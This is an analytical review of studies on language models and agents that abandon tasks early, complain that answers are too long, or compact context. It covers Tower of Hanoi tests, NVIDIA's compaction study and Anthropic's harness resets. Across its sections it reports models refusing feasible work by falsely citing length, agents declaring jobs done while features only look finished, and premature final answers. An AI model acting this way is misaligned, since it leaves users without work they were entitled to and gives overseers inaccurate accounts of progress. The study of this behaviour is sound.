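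The judges also flagged 21.2% of the texts that the people had passed, and missed 20.0% of those the people had flagged. At that 21.2% rate, a judge would flag about 16 of Sonnet 4.5's 75 failures even if none contained a real length complaint, which is twice as many as the study's judge flagged. The shares for o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash are also below 21.2%, so the table is no evidence that any of these three models quits over length. The error rates come from a small sample of fifty texts and may differ between models. The shares for Sonnet 3.7 and R1 are far too high for judging errors to explain.

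### Did every answer fit?

According to the paper, each puzzle needed fewer tokens than the model's output limit allowed. Its appendix gives the numbers to check this, such as about 25 tokens per move for the Claude models and about 13 for the others. The counts differ because the companies split text into tokens differently.

| Disks | Moves | Tokens for the list, Claude | Tokens for the list, other models | Solved by Sonnet 3.7 | Solved by Sonnet 4.5 |
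| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 31 | 775 | 403 | 98% | 100% |
| 7 | 127 | 3,175 | 1,651 | 74% | 82% |
| 8 | 255 | 6,375 | 3,315 | 41% | 55% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 25,575 | 13,299 | 8% | 16% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 102,375 | 53,235 | 0% | 2% |

Both Claude models had an output limit of 64,000 tokens, so by this count the 12-disk answer could not fit, and Sonnet 3.7 was right when it wrote that the full list would be too long. R1 and Kimi K2 Thinking had a limit of 60,000, which left under 7,000 tokens for reasoning besides the list. A model that worked out the moves in its reasoning and then copied them into its answer would need room for the list twice. At 12 disks, only o4-mini had that much room, with a limit of 128,000.

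If the token count per move is right, Sonnet 4.5's 2% success rate at 12 disks can't be, because fitting 4,095 moves into 64,000 tokens leaves fewer than 16 tokens for each move. The rate is also odd because 2% of 30 puzzles is 0.6 of a puzzle. Either the token count is too high or the success rate is wrong, and the paper doesn't resolve the discrepancy.

Dropping the 12-disk puzzles weakens the result for Sonnet 3.7 but doesn't remove it. Even if the judge flagged all 30 of its failures at that size, about 33 of its other 56 failures (59%) still came with a length complaint. At 10 disks and below, every list fits with room to spare, even if the model writes it out twice. So some models write that an answer is too long when it would fit.

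### Could the models have solved the puzzles they abandoned?

A model may be unable to solve a task even when it has room for the answer. Igbinedion and colleagues write in their conference summary that the models "often possess the right skills but give up too early". This reopens a 2025 argument over the same puzzle.

*The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), a paper from Apple, reported that the accuracy of reasoning models on the Tower of Hanoi puzzle collapses beyond about seven or eight disks. Lawsen (2025) replied in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* that the models were choosing to stop, and cited a posted answer in which a model wrote, "The pattern continues, but to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here." Lawsen estimated that a more compact format would take 10 tokens a move. At that rate, a 64,000-token limit has room for 12 disks, so models that stopped before nine were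 well short of the limit. Lawsen also asked several models for a short program that would print the moves for 15 disks. Nearly all the programs were correct, and each took under 5,000 tokens. But Lawsen ran only a few trials, and the Apple researchers point out that standard solutions probably appear in the models' training data.

The models' mistakes are better evidence than their programs. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, models that attempted the 255 moves of the eight-disk Tower of Hanoi typically made their first illegal or wrong move around move 40. With ten disks, they went wrong within the first 100 of about 1,000 moves. In both cases, the models were far from any limit. Putting the solution method in the prompt didn't help.

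In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) tested Gemini 2.5 Pro on the Towers of Hanoi without requiring a long answer. They asked for only the next few moves, then started a new request from the resulting position, and repeated this until the model solved the puzzle or made a mistake. It still failed consistently on puzzles with about eight or more disks. It also used fewer tokens per request on those puzzles, even though each request needed only a short answer. The same model could write long answers to other puzzles, reliably solving river-crossing problems that took up to 200 moves.

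A long list of moves is also more likely to contain a mistake. A model that gets each move right 99.9% of the time, and never notices its mistakes, will solve the puzzle about 77% of the time with eight disks, 36% with ten and less than 2% with twelve. Lawsen objects to this kind of calculation because models can notice and adapt, but it shows that a model could know the method perfectly and still fail with plenty of room left.

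The MIT results fit this account better than the conference summary suggests. Gemini 2.5 Flash almost never complained about length and had the lowest accuracy of the six models. Sonnet 4.5 complained far less than Sonnet 3.7, yet it solved only 16% of the ten-disk puzzles, compared with 8% for Sonnet 3.7. If complaining about length had kept Sonnet 3.7 from solving most of the large puzzles it could have solved, the newer model should have had a much larger lead. Sonnet 3.7 probably abandoned some seven- and eight-disk puzzles it could have solved, since it succeeded fairly often at those sizes, but most of the ten-disk puzzles it abandoned would likely have ended in a wrong answer.

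### Did the models expect to run out?

Igbinedion and colleagues argue that models quit because they overestimate how many tokens the answer needs. They measure this with a ratio:

*T* = tokens the model estimated ÷ tokens it actually used

A ratio of 1 is a perfect estimate. The averages are winsorized, meaning that the most extreme 1% of values at each end are replaced with the value at that cut-off, so that a few wild guesses don't dominate. With a length complaint, the average ratio was about 1.24, equivalent to guessing 1,240 tokens for a 1,000-token answer. Without one, it was about 0.81, equivalent to guessing 810 tokens.

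Igbinedion and colleagues asked for the estimate after the model had finished, by showing it the answer it had written and telling it to count the tokens, leaving out the reasoning. The estimate wasn't a prediction, so it can show how well a model counts the tokens in a text but not what the model expected when it decided to stop. It therefore doesn't support their description of the result as a self-fulfilling prophecy, in which a model predicts a huge answer and so never seriously tries.

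The difference between the groups could also have come from answer length. An answer that breaks off after a few moves is short, while a complete list may run to thousands of tokens. If models' guesses tend toward the middle, they will be too high for short texts and too low for long ones. The ratio would then differ between the groups regardless of why some answers stopped early.

Even taken as a forecast, an error of 24% is too small to explain most of the complaints. A ten-disk list takes a Claude model 25,575 tokens. A 24% overestimate raises that to about 31,700, which is still less than half of the limit, and puts a seven-disk list under 4,000. An error of that size would make an answer that fits seem too long only at 12 disks. A model that calls a seven-disk answer too long must either have a wrong estimate of its limit, which the prompt never mentioned, or have learned in training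 to keep answers short.

Researchers have collected real forecasts in other settings, and those are usually too low. Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, asked eight models to predict how many tokens they would use to fix each of 500 real software bugs, after letting them look through the code and run commands. All eight, including Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4.5, consistently underestimated. Their forecasts were also only loosely related to actual use. The strongest correlation was 0.39, where 1 is perfect, for Sonnet 4.5's forecasts of the tokens it would write.

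Some of that error is unavoidable, because the same agent can use several times as many tokens on one attempt as on another. Models also underestimated most the history that the harness resends at every step, and that part of the bias doesn't apply to a puzzle answered in one reply. Still, the forecasts were too low, like the mid-task estimates in *BAGEN*, and underestimates should keep an agent working too long. Neither study looked separately at the runs in which an agent gave up, so a minority of forecasts could have been too high even though the average was too low.

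It may become possible to measure a model's expectation of length without asking the model for it. *How Much is Left?* (2026) describes a probe, a simple formula fitted to a model's internal activity, that estimates how many tokens of a reply are still to come. On ordinary text, in models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, its error was 57% to 88% of a statistical baseline's. When a model wrote "Wait" and began to reconsider, the probe's estimate rose by more than 70 tokens on average. Using such a probe on Hanoi answers would take some care, because it estimates how much the model is going to write. Just before a model gives up, the estimate should be small, even if the model expects the full solution to be long.

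### Accuracy and length

Errors and complaints about length are both more common with large puzzles and with weak models, so simply comparing answers with and without complaints would be misleading. Igbinedion and colleagues adjusted for this with a fixed-effects regression, which gives each model and each puzzle size its own baseline and estimates how much answers with a length complaint differ from what those baselines predict.

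After the adjustment, answers with a complaint were 15.3 percentage points less likely to be correct (standard error 2.6 points). Among the 1,007 correct answers in the analysis, those with a complaint used about 2,320 more tokens than those without one. Igbinedion and colleagues report this as 54% longer, which implies a baseline of about 4,300 tokens. All shortest solutions to a given puzzle have the same number of moves, so most of the extra tokens were probably reasoning.

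This association could arise without complaints causing failures. A model that has lost track of the disks may cite length as a reason to stop. A struggling model also tends to reason for longer, which gives it more chances to remark on length. Part of the accuracy gap comes from the definition, since a model that says the list is too long and writes half of it is always wrong. The adjustment is also crude, because it assumes that an extra disk lowers every model's accuracy by the same amount. All six models solved everything at two disks, but their success rates at eight ranged from 22% to 61%.

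Igbinedion and colleagues repeated the test with a different puzzle, finding the shortest path across square grids with blocked cells, ranging from 5×5 to 12×12. Answers with a complaint were again much less accurate, though this time the comparison didn't adjust for model or grid size. Correct answers with complaints were shorter than other correct answers, the opposite of the Hanoi result. This doesn't support the claim that worry about space makes models long-winded, although the paper describes the pattern as mirroring the Hanoi results.

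The grid answers were also short. The paper estimates about 6,900 tokens for the largest grid, but that assumes the model redraws the whole grid after each move. The prompt asked only for lines such as "Move UP", and the shortest path on that grid takes 24 moves, so a full answer needs around a hundred tokens. If a model really did treat 24 short lines as too many to write, a miscounted budget would not easily explain it. It is at least as likely that the complaints were about the reasoning, or that the judge misread it.

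### Training the complaints away

Igbinedion and colleagues then tried to change the behaviour by fine-tuning GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model from OpenAI that wasn't one of the original six. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on chosen examples. The researchers used correct Hanoi answers from this model and stronger models, and kept only those whose reasoning didn't include complaints about length. The training targeted only the reasoning, so the model wasn't learning to copy lists of moves.

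One comparison used a second copy of the model, trained on all the correct answers, including those with complaints. Both copies trained on even numbers of disks and were tested on odd numbers, and on grid paths that neither had seen in training. Each row of the table covers only 30 problems, so a rise from 3.3% to 30.0% on the 5×5 grids, for example, means 9 problems solved instead of 1.

| Test (30 problems each) | Before training | Trained on complaint-free answers | Trained on all correct answers |
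| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hanoi, 3 disks | 29 | 29 | 28 |
| Hanoi, 5 disks | 23 | 25 | 14 |
| Hanoi, 7 disks | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Grid path, 5×5 | 1 | 9 | 7 |
| Grid path, 7×7 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Grid path, 9×9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The complaints became less common, dropping from 28% to 12% at five disks and from 63% to 34% at seven. On the 30 seven-disk puzzles, that is a drop from roughly 19 complaints to 10, and the model solved one more puzzle. A seven-disk answer takes a model like this one about 1,650 tokens, so the model was wrong to complain about length. When it stopped complaining, it mostly attempted the puzzles and failed, writing as many as 38,000 tokens on some wrong answers.

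The filter clearly mattered at five disks, where the two trained copies solved 25 and 14. Igbinedion and colleagues take this as evidence that removing the complaints made the difference. But correct answers with complaints were also 54% longer, so the filter also removed the most laboured reasoning. The difference may have come from training on tidier examples instead. A control that matched the two training sets on reasoning length would separate the two explanations.

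Most of the gain on grid paths doesn't depend on filtering out complaints. The copy trained on all correct answers also improved on the 5×5 grids, from 1 solved to 7, so the filter could account for only 2 of the 8 extra problems the filtered copy solved. A difference of 2 in 30 could easily be luck.

### From one long answer to an agent session

Each model in the MIT experiment had to write everything in one reply, without tools, so the limit it faced was the output limit. An agent migrating 40 files one at a time writes only about 1,700 tokens per file and never gets near that limit, but its context window fills up over many steps.

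Some of this may still carry over, because a model that will call a 1,650-token answer too long can't be relied on to judge whether four more files will fit in 39,000 tokens. But the direct parallel is a user asking for all 40 files in one reply.

Su, Marques and colleagues (2025), in *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks*, turned the puzzle into an agent task. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3.1 made one move per tool call, saw the resulting position and received the full history of moves at every step. They could also end the game at any time. If the length of the answer had been holding the models back, they should have solved larger puzzles this way. Instead, they failed on smaller puzzles than when they wrote the whole solution at once.

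The failures came from loops, in which a model returned to a position it had already visited and often made the same moves again. With eight disks, it repeated its earlier moves about 40% of the time. Su and colleagues ran each setting only once, on two models, so the exact sizes at which the models failed aren't reliable. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which got stuck in loops as an agent, also produced the most complaints about length in the MIT study.

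The coding agents that Bai and colleagues recorded persisted similarly. All eight models failed on 100 of the 500 software bugs, and most used more tokens on those bugs than on the 230 that every model fixed. Kimi K2 used about two million more per bug. Bai and colleagues think the agents probably can't tell when a task is beyond them, so they keep rereading files and retrying.

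## What do agents do when warned that their context is nearly full?

The Hanoi experiment tested single long answers, not the late-session rushing that Cognition had described. Devoto and colleagues came closer in their November 2026 study at NVIDIA. They let agents work until the window was nearly full, warned them, and recorded whether they made room or gave a final answer. They mainly wanted to compare two ways of managing context, so only a small part of the paper covers early wrap-up.

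### Two ways to manage a window

The agents ran in NOOA, NVIDIA's open-source harness, and worked on two sets of tasks. In OfficeQA Pro v2, agents answer 90 questions about US federal receipts and expenditures by searching and reading a large collection of documents. MLE-bench Lite has 22 machine-learning competitions from Kaggle, in which agents have to inspect the data, write and debug code, and submit predictions.

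Devoto and colleagues limited each agent's context to between 8,000 and 512,000 tokens. With a small limit, an ordinary task can fill the context several times over, much as a far longer task would fill a full-sized window.

In the harness-driven condition, the harness compacted the session whenever it reached 80% of the budget. It kept the initial instructions and the ten latest events word for word and had a model summarise the rest.

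In the model-driven condition, the model chose when to compact. It could replace any stretch of its history with a summary it wrote, and later fetch the original from an archive. The harness gave it a live indicator of context use and an instruction to consider compacting only once use reached 85%. Near the limit, the harness also added a warning to the request.

A model that kept going despite the warning would eventually send a request that exceeded the budget. The harness then deleted the oldest events and tried again. After three failures, the run counted as a wrong answer.

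### Answering instead of making room

Devoto and colleagues followed each run at a budget of 64,000 tokens from the first warning until the model either compacted its context or gave a final answer. Claude Opus 5.5 mostly acknowledged the warning and answered, while the other three models mostly compacted and kept working.

| Model | Tasks in which it compacted (all budgets) | Typical shrinkage per compaction | Usual response to the first warning at 64,000 tokens |
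| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 42–53% | 3.7 times | Compacted, often after reading the tool's documentation |
| Kimi K3 | 42–53% | 2.1 times | Compacted, often immediately |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 42–53% | 1.8 times | Compacted, often after looking through its history |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4% | 1.5 times | Gave a final answer |

In the 40-file migration, an agent with a 64,000-token budget would have 56,000 tokens in its context after 12 steps, with four files finished and room for two more steps. If it stopped and reported back at that point, it would leave 36 files unfinished. If it compacted as Kimi typically did, its context would shrink to about 27,000 tokens, leaving room for 12 more steps, enough for another four files. It would have to compact about ten times to finish the job.

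With the migration, anyone who opens the folder can see that 36 files are missing. But an agent answering a research question can always give a figure, even if it hasn't found the right document, and the reader can't tell from the figure how hard the agent looked.

### Were the answers premature?

The study doesn't show that the answers that followed a warning came too early. Devoto and colleagues don't report how many of them were correct, or whether Opus would have done better if it had kept searching. An agent that has already read the right table should answer, however full its context window is.

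The overall scores are some evidence that Opus stopped too soon. On OfficeQA Pro v2, it scored lower when it managed its own context than when the harness did, and the difference disappeared only at large budgets, as we would expect if Opus cut its research short when space was tight. But a model that almost never compacts will also tend to exceed its budget, and the harness then deletes its oldest evidence, which could also lower the score. The published totals don't separate these two effects.

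Only the model-driven agents had a warning, a usage indicator, a timing instruction and an unfamiliar tool, so a lower score could come from any of these differences.

A more direct test would be to copy each run at the first warning and continue the copy in a much larger window, without the warning. If the copies gave clearly better answers than the originals, that would mean Opus had been stopping too early. The NVIDIA study didn't include this comparison.

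Stopping early can also be the right decision. Lin and colleagues, who measured how well agents forecast their token use, found that it saved 28–64% of the tokens in runs that ended in failure. The NVIDIA results don't rule out the possibility that Opus tended to stop on questions it was going to get wrong anyway, in which case it lost nothing by stopping.

GPT-6.1 Sol benefited most from controlling its own context. At a 32,000-token budget, it scored 21% on the research questions (about 19 correct answers) when the harness managed its context and 56% (about 50) when it did so itself. Kimi's gains were small, from 41% to 43% at 32,000 tokens and from 52% to 57% at 64,000, but it also processed fewer input tokens at both budgets. On the machine-learning competitions, the choice of method mattered much less, and only at the tightest budgets, probably because those tasks need less context.

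Some of GPT's gain may come from a baseline that works badly in small windows. The harness always kept the ten latest events, and if those were long document extracts, they could fill most of a 32,000-token window, so compaction would free very little space. Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents*, found that managing context helps most when the window is small, mainly because it prevents overflow from ending the run. A higher score at a small budget may therefore mean that fewer runs broke down, not that the agent made a better decision about when to stop.

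Shrinking the window is also an imperfect substitute for a long task. An agent with a 64,000-token budget gets its warning after fairly little work, before it has built up the hundreds of thousands of tokens at which developers report context rot. An agent that has been working for eight hours might respond differently to the same warning.

### The same model under other instructions

Opus's 4% figure depends heavily on one sentence in the prompt. When Devoto and colleagues removed the instruction to wait until 85%, Opus compacted regularly. With a 128,000-token budget, its median first compaction came at only 16% of the budget, or about 20,000 tokens.

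The instruction may have delayed compaction until too little room was left to do it easily. At 85% of a 64,000-token budget, an agent has 9,600 tokens left in which to choose what to replace and write a summary, and a short answer takes less room. The words "consider compacting only" may also have discouraged Opus from compacting at that point. Both explanations are guesses, and the study doesn't show whether Opus still answered at the warning after the instruction was removed.

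Another experiment supports the view that Opus will compact when the prompt encourages it. In *CTXAgent*, Busch, Tacke and colleagues (2026) gave seven models a compaction tool and one paragraph of guidance, which recommended compacting after finishing a substantial piece of work. The models had a million-token window and weren't shown how much of it they had used. In sessions of 101 to 115 turns, a scripted user set one programming or science task after another.

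Opus 5.5 compacted its context three or four times per session, each time after finishing an exercise or problem, and never let it exceed 80,000 tokens. In one session of 212 turns, it compacted 11 times. The tools lowered the cost for both Opus and GPT-6.1 Sol compared with letting the history grow. Their scores fell by only a few percent on these sessions and rose on a harder set.

This experiment can't show whether Opus would have quit a long task, though. The script sent the next task whatever the agent did, so the agent couldn't end the session early. It also had a natural place to compact after each task. In the NVIDIA study, an agent researching a single question had no such break, and giving an answer ended the run.

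Other models compacted less often under the same guidance. Claude Sonnet 5.5 compacted in one of its three sessions, and its context grew to 212,000 and 280,000 tokens in the other two. Haiku 5.5 and Muse Wonder never compacted, although they replaced some tool results with short notes. None of these models came close to filling its million-token window, so not compacting was reasonable.

LangChain's *Autonomous context compression* (2026) describes similar reluctance. LangChain, which makes software for building agents, added a compaction tool to its own harness and tested it on Terminal-Bench 2, a set of command-line tasks. It saw no agent choose to compact. But LangChain had tuned the tool to be conservative, and its harness compacted automatically at 85% of the window, so the agents had little need to do it themselves.

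A reminder near the limit doesn't always make a Claude model finish. In *Context Language Models*, Shao, Shen and colleagues (2026) let models edit their context as if it were a file, and reminded them to do so when 2,048 tokens remained. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a window of about 32,000 tokens and up to 100 scored attempts at several mathematical problems, including packing 26 circles as efficiently as possible. By step 332 of one run, the agent had made 86 attempts, and it rewrote its history as a record of results with a ranked list of untried ideas.

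The agent must have cleared its context many times to get that far in such a small window. But it had little reason to stop, since a packing can always be improved and the agent knew how many attempts it was allowed. Sonnet 4.6 is also a different model from Opus 5.5, so we can't tell from this comparison whether the type of task made the difference.

Shao and colleagues also found that adding one sentence to the prompt could change when a model compacted. For instance, it could make the model compact at a particular length or after answering each part of a question. Together with the NVIDIA result, this is good evidence that compaction timing isn't a fixed trait of a model, so how often a model compacts in one harness is a poor guide to how often it will in another.

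### Compacting too early

Removing the 85% instruction also moved the first compaction much earlier for other models. The table gives the median amount of context in use when that compaction happened.

| Model | Context budget | With the instruction | Without it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kimi K3 | 128,000 | 84% (about 108,000 tokens) | 29% (about 37,000) |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 256,000 | 83% (about 212,000 tokens) | 40% (about 102,000) |
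| Claude Opus 5.5 | 128,000 | Almost never compacted | 16% (about 20,000) |

GPT-6.1 Sol's timing changed less. Devoto and colleagues use "context anxiety" to mean early compaction. The agent keeps working, but its summary may leave out a figure it needs later.

Without the instruction, Kimi and DeepSeek scored about 8 points below the harness-driven baseline at budgets of 128,000 tokens and above. Both benchmarks are small. A score near 50% on a single run of 90 questions has a standard error of about 5 points, so an 8-point gap for one model at one budget could easily be chance. The gap is more convincing because two models lost a similar amount, but I would still treat the size of the loss as uncertain.

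Opus compacted earlier than either of the other two models, yet its accuracy didn't change comparably. Early compaction alone therefore doesn't seem to lower scores. The result must also depend on what the model discards and what it is doing when it compacts.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested the importance of timing more directly in *Self-Compacting Language Model Agents*. At regular intervals, their harness prompted the model to decide whether to compact, using a rubric. The model was supposed to compact if it had just settled part of the problem or was nearing an answer, and to wait if it was in the middle of a derivation or stuck. They compared this with compacting automatically whenever the context reached 30% of the window.

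With the rubric, three search agents typically compacted well before the 30% mark, and their answers improved. GLM-4.7-Flash, for example, averaged 46.4% across three sets of search questions, compared with 41.5% for the automatic rule and 36.6% with no compaction. When Li and colleagues removed the rubric and let the model decide on its own, it averaged 41.0%, no better than the automatic rule. On these tasks, compacting early helped when the model did it at a sensible point.

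In one of their examples, a question about a mushroom required the agent to establish four facts. Without compaction, the agent used up its budget on unproductive reasoning and never answered. With compaction at fixed intervals, a badly timed summary erased facts the agent had checked, and it guessed the wrong mushroom. With the rubric, each summary came just after the agent confirmed a fact, and it answered correctly. The agent that guessed had lost its evidence and had received no warning about space, although its guess looks like giving up on the research.

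Li and colleagues also measured what can go wrong when a model keeps working after it has found the answer. They had a small model, Qwen3-4B, attempt competition mathematics problems and summarise its work 12 times along the way. After a summary, its answer changed from wrong to right 1,486 times and from right to wrong 1,009 times. The model scored 41.4%, but it would have scored 52.9% if it had skipped the summary whenever its current answer was correct.

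No real agent can follow that rule, because it would have to know which of its answers are correct. The calculation shows that continuing can also make results worse, at least for a small model. Some of Opus's quick answers after a warning may have been correct ones that more work would have made wrong.

### Does the model know how full its window is?

A model could compact early because it overestimates the size of its context. In *LLM Agents Are Latent Context Managers*, Xu, Li and Zhang (2026) stopped four models partway through real tasks and asked how many tokens their transcripts contained. The median error was between 43% and 84% of the true size, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the least accurate. This fits Cognition's report that Sonnet 4.5 misjudged its remaining room, although Xu and colleagues don't say whether the model's estimates were too high or too low. When a display listed the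 size of each part of the context, all four models reported the total correctly.

The display also changed what agents did. Gemini 3 Flash was tested on 75 long tasks with a 128,000-token budget, and could archive parts of its history and retrieve them later. It solved 38 tasks with the display and 28 without it, using the same archive. Without the display, agents archived material 255 times and retrieved it 57 times. With it, they archived material 69 times and retrieved it 105 times. Agents that don't know how much room they have seem to archive too much and retrieve too little.

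However, this can't be the main cause of early compaction in the NVIDIA study, because those models had a live indicator of context use. Kimi still compacted at 29%. It may have a habit of keeping its history short, which Devoto and colleagues suggest it could have learned from training that penalised long runs.

Devoto and colleagues also conjecture that training explains GPT's success, since Codex's experimental mode lets the model manage its own context. A thread on OpenAI's forum, *Experimental Context Management / Compaction in Codex*, describes a tool in that mode that lets the agent open a fresh window and continue from saved notes. But this feature doesn't show how OpenAI trained GPT-6.1 Sol, and nobody outside the companies knows how any of the four models learned to respond to a nearly full window.

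Once the context exceeds the budget, Xu and colleagues' harness disables every action except archiving and deleting, so the agent can't search, run commands or give a final answer until it has made room. In NVIDIA's harness, an agent could respond to the warning by answering straight away, and Opus mostly did.

The restriction applies only after the context has gone over the budget, so an agent could still wrap up just before that point. Xu and colleagues don't report how often their agents stopped early. They found that, on research questions with a window of about 12,000 tokens, agents with the display and archive searched for longer than agents with neither, and answered 58.0% of the questions correctly, compared with 39.3%.

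## Do compaction, fresh sessions and handoff notes keep agents working?

A harness can make room in the context window itself, either by compacting the session at a set point or by starting a new session that continues from written notes. Developers use both methods to get agents through tasks that are too big for one window. But both discard most of what the agent has read, which can give it a new reason to stop.

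### Compaction step by step

Pi, Earendil's coding agent, handles compaction in a typical way. When a turn ends with the window nearly full, Pi keeps the latest messages word for word, up to 20,000 tokens by default, or roughly 5 to 20 turns. In a separate request, it asks a language model to summarize the goal, progress and key decisions from the older messages. Earendil notes that this can be a different model from the one doing the work. The session then resumes with the system prompt, tool definitions, summary and retained messages. In most harnesses the agent pauses during compaction, according to *Slipstream* (2026), a paper on checking these summaries.

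Harnesses differ in what they keep word for word after compaction. OpenClaw, an agent system examined in *Prune the Summary, Not the History* (Min and Chen, 2026), keeps some messages from the start of the conversation and the latest ones. *Anthropic Context Engineering*, a set of notes on the company's advice, describes an agent that continues with the summary and the five files it opened most recently. OpenCode, an open-source coding agent, keeps only the system prompt and the summary, and adds an instruction to continue. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) point out in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* that the user's original request then survives only if the summary repeats it. That is a risk in a long job, because the first message usually sets out how much there is to do.

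Suppose the 40-file migration runs in a 200,000-token window, and the harness compacts at 167,000 tokens, even in the middle of a turn. The agent reaches that threshold after step 49, with 16 files finished and the seventeenth open. The harness keeps the last six steps (18,000 tokens), which cover most of file 15, all of file 16 and the reading of file 17. A model condenses the other 43 steps from 129,000 tokens to, say, 4,000. This 97% cut is within the 90–99% range that *Parallel Context Compaction for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Serving* (2026) gives for current systems.

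Including its 20,000 opening tokens, the session resumes at 42,000 tokens. It fills up again at step 91, with 30 files finished, and compacts a second time. The agent then finishes the last ten files without filling the context window again.

After compaction, a naming rule that the agent worked out while editing the third file survives only if the summary includes it. The second summary is more likely to lose the rule, because the model writes it from the first summary, not from the original messages.

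Compaction also can't help an agent that stops too early to reach it, such as one that reports the migration complete at step 47 when compaction would have started at step 49.

### A fresh session with notes

In a context reset, the new session receives none of the old conversation. It starts with the standing instructions and reads whatever the previous session left in files.

In the migration, the first session could finish 16 files and use one more step to write handoff notes listing the finished files, the remaining files and the naming rule. Each later session might need three steps to read the notes, look through the commit history (the record of saved changes to the code) and run the tests. The second session would then finish 15 files and the third the last nine. The harness could instead start a new session for every file.

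| | One session with compaction | Three sessions with notes | One session per file |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Steps | 120 | 128 | 280 |
| Most tokens in the window | 168,000 | 167,000 | 41,000 |
| Tokens sent to the model in total | 11.6 million | 10.9 million | 8.1 million |

On these assumptions, the three-session version takes eight extra steps and uses about the same number of tokens. One session per file needs more than twice as many steps but sends fewer tokens, because no session builds up much history. The figures would change for larger projects, where a new session may need far more than three steps to find the information it needs.

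After compaction, the agent still has its last few steps in full, while after a reset it has only the notes. Anything the agent didn't write down before the reset is lost unless the files show it. But notes on disk stay as the agent wrote them, and a person can read and correct them between sessions.

### Anthropic's resets and why it dropped them

In March 2026, Anthropic described using both compaction and fresh sessions in harnesses that build whole applications over several hours. Sonnet 4.5's tendency to wrap up early was so strong that compaction alone didn't produce good work on long tasks. So the engineers had the harness clear the context window and start a fresh agent with a structured handoff covering the previous agent's state and the next steps. They considered these resets essential, though the resets made the harness harder to coordinate and added tokens and delay to every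 run.

The engineers then built a new harness around Opus 4.5. That model had "largely removed that behavior on its own", so they dropped the resets and ran each build as one continuous session with automatic compaction. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* goes further, reporting that when the same harness ran on Opus 4.5, the behaviour was gone and the resets were "dead weight".

Prabaker and Wilson (2026), two other Anthropic employees, gave a different chronology in their talk *How to Build Agents That Run for Hours (Without Losing the Plot)*. Prabaker said that Opus 4.5 had context anxiety and that the problem disappeared with Opus 4.6. The written accounts are probably right, because they agree with each other and the March post describes an Opus 4.5 build without resets. Still, "largely removed" allows for some early wrap-up in Opus 4.5, which Prabaker may have had in mind.

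Anthropic did not publish how many Sonnet 4.5 sessions ended early with compaction, how many did so with resets, or how often Opus 4.5 still ended sessions early. It also published no controlled runs in which only the method of making room in the context window changed.

The comparison between the two models has other problems. The new harness also added a planning agent and a testing agent that sent back failed work, which could have hidden an early stop by the building agent. And Opus 4.5 apparently didn't get the notices about remaining tokens that Sonnet 4.5 did. The behaviour may have faded because Opus 4.5 was less prone to it, because it wasn't shown a falling token count, or both.

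A long continuous session can also leave work undone for reasons unrelated to context space. After moving to Opus 4.6, the engineers asked for a browser-based music studio, and the building agent worked for over two hours without resets. The testing agent then found that some features only looked finished. The record button switched on and off without capturing sound, and users couldn't drag clips along the timeline.

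### The "clean slate" explanation

Starting a new session stopped agents from wrapping up early when compaction didn't. According to Anthropic, compaction "doesn't give the agent a clean slate", so context anxiety can persist, whereas a new session starts without it.

Context length alone can't explain why agents finish early. In the migration, the compacted session resumes at 42,000 tokens and a fresh session starts work at 29,000 after reading its notes, both far below 167,000. If a nearly full window were the only cause, either method should have fixed the problem.

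For the explanation to hold, the compacted context must still contain some sign that the session is near its end, and the model must act on it. There are a few places such a sign could be:

- The retained messages may include the model's own remarks about running low on space.
- With Sonnet 4.5, they may include old token notices, such as one showing 33,000 tokens remaining after step 49.
- The summary may describe the agent as finishing up, if the agent had already begun to rush when compaction started.

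If any of these is the cause, developers could fix it without a reset by deleting the stale notices or rewriting the summary. In that case, the problem should also be milder in a harness like OpenCode, which keeps no recent messages, than in one like Pi. OpenCode's default is already close to a reset, since the model starts with a fresh context and a page of notes. The difference between a "clean slate" and compaction may then be in what the notes contain.

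Resets could also have worked for reasons other than giving the agent a fresh context window. An agent that tends to quit when its window is 80% full will quit before a harness compacts at 83%, but not if the harness ends the session before the window reaches 80%. Quitting also does little harm when the harness always starts another session. Sonnet 4.5 could have kept wrapping up early in every session, and the project would still have moved forward as long as the notes listed the remaining work.

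An experiment could separate these explanations. A researcher would copy each of a set of Sonnet 4.5 runs three times just before compaction. The first copy would continue after ordinary compaction. The second would continue after compaction with every token count and remark about space removed. The third would start as a new session, with the same summary as its notes. Suppose the third copy finished more files than the first. If the second did no better than the first, the new session itself would explain the gain. If the second matched the third, the leftover token counts and remarks would explain why the first did worse.

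### The session that declares the job done

Resets also cause a kind of early stop that is less likely with compaction. Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* (November 2025) describes Opus 4.5 working across many context windows on a short request such as "build a clone of claude.ai", Anthropic's chat site.

The agent failed in two ways. Sometimes it tried to build everything at once and ran out of context partway through a feature. In the next session, it found half-written code with no explanation and spent much of its time guessing what had happened and getting the basic app to work again. This happened even with compaction, because the summaries didn't always include clear instructions. Later in a project, after some features were working, the agent would start a new session, see the progress and declare the job done.

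In that second failure, a new session stops because it mistakes a partly built app for a finished one. The earlier sessions had information about the features still planned, but it was lost with their context. This isn't early wrap-up in Cognition's sense, because the new session's window is nearly empty. A fresh start may remove a model's worry about space, but the model can still stop early because it lacks that information.

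The risk depends on whether the existing files show what work is missing. In the migration, a new session can search the folder for the old library and find the 24 files that still use it. But if a chat site lacks a search box, nothing in the site shows that the user wanted one.

Anthropic's solution was to have the agent write down the whole job before starting it. In the first session, the agent gets a special prompt to create a start-up script, a progress file, a first commit and a list of every feature the finished app should have. For the claude.ai clone, the list had over 200 features. Each entry describes something a user should be able to do, gives the steps for testing it, and is initially marked "failing".

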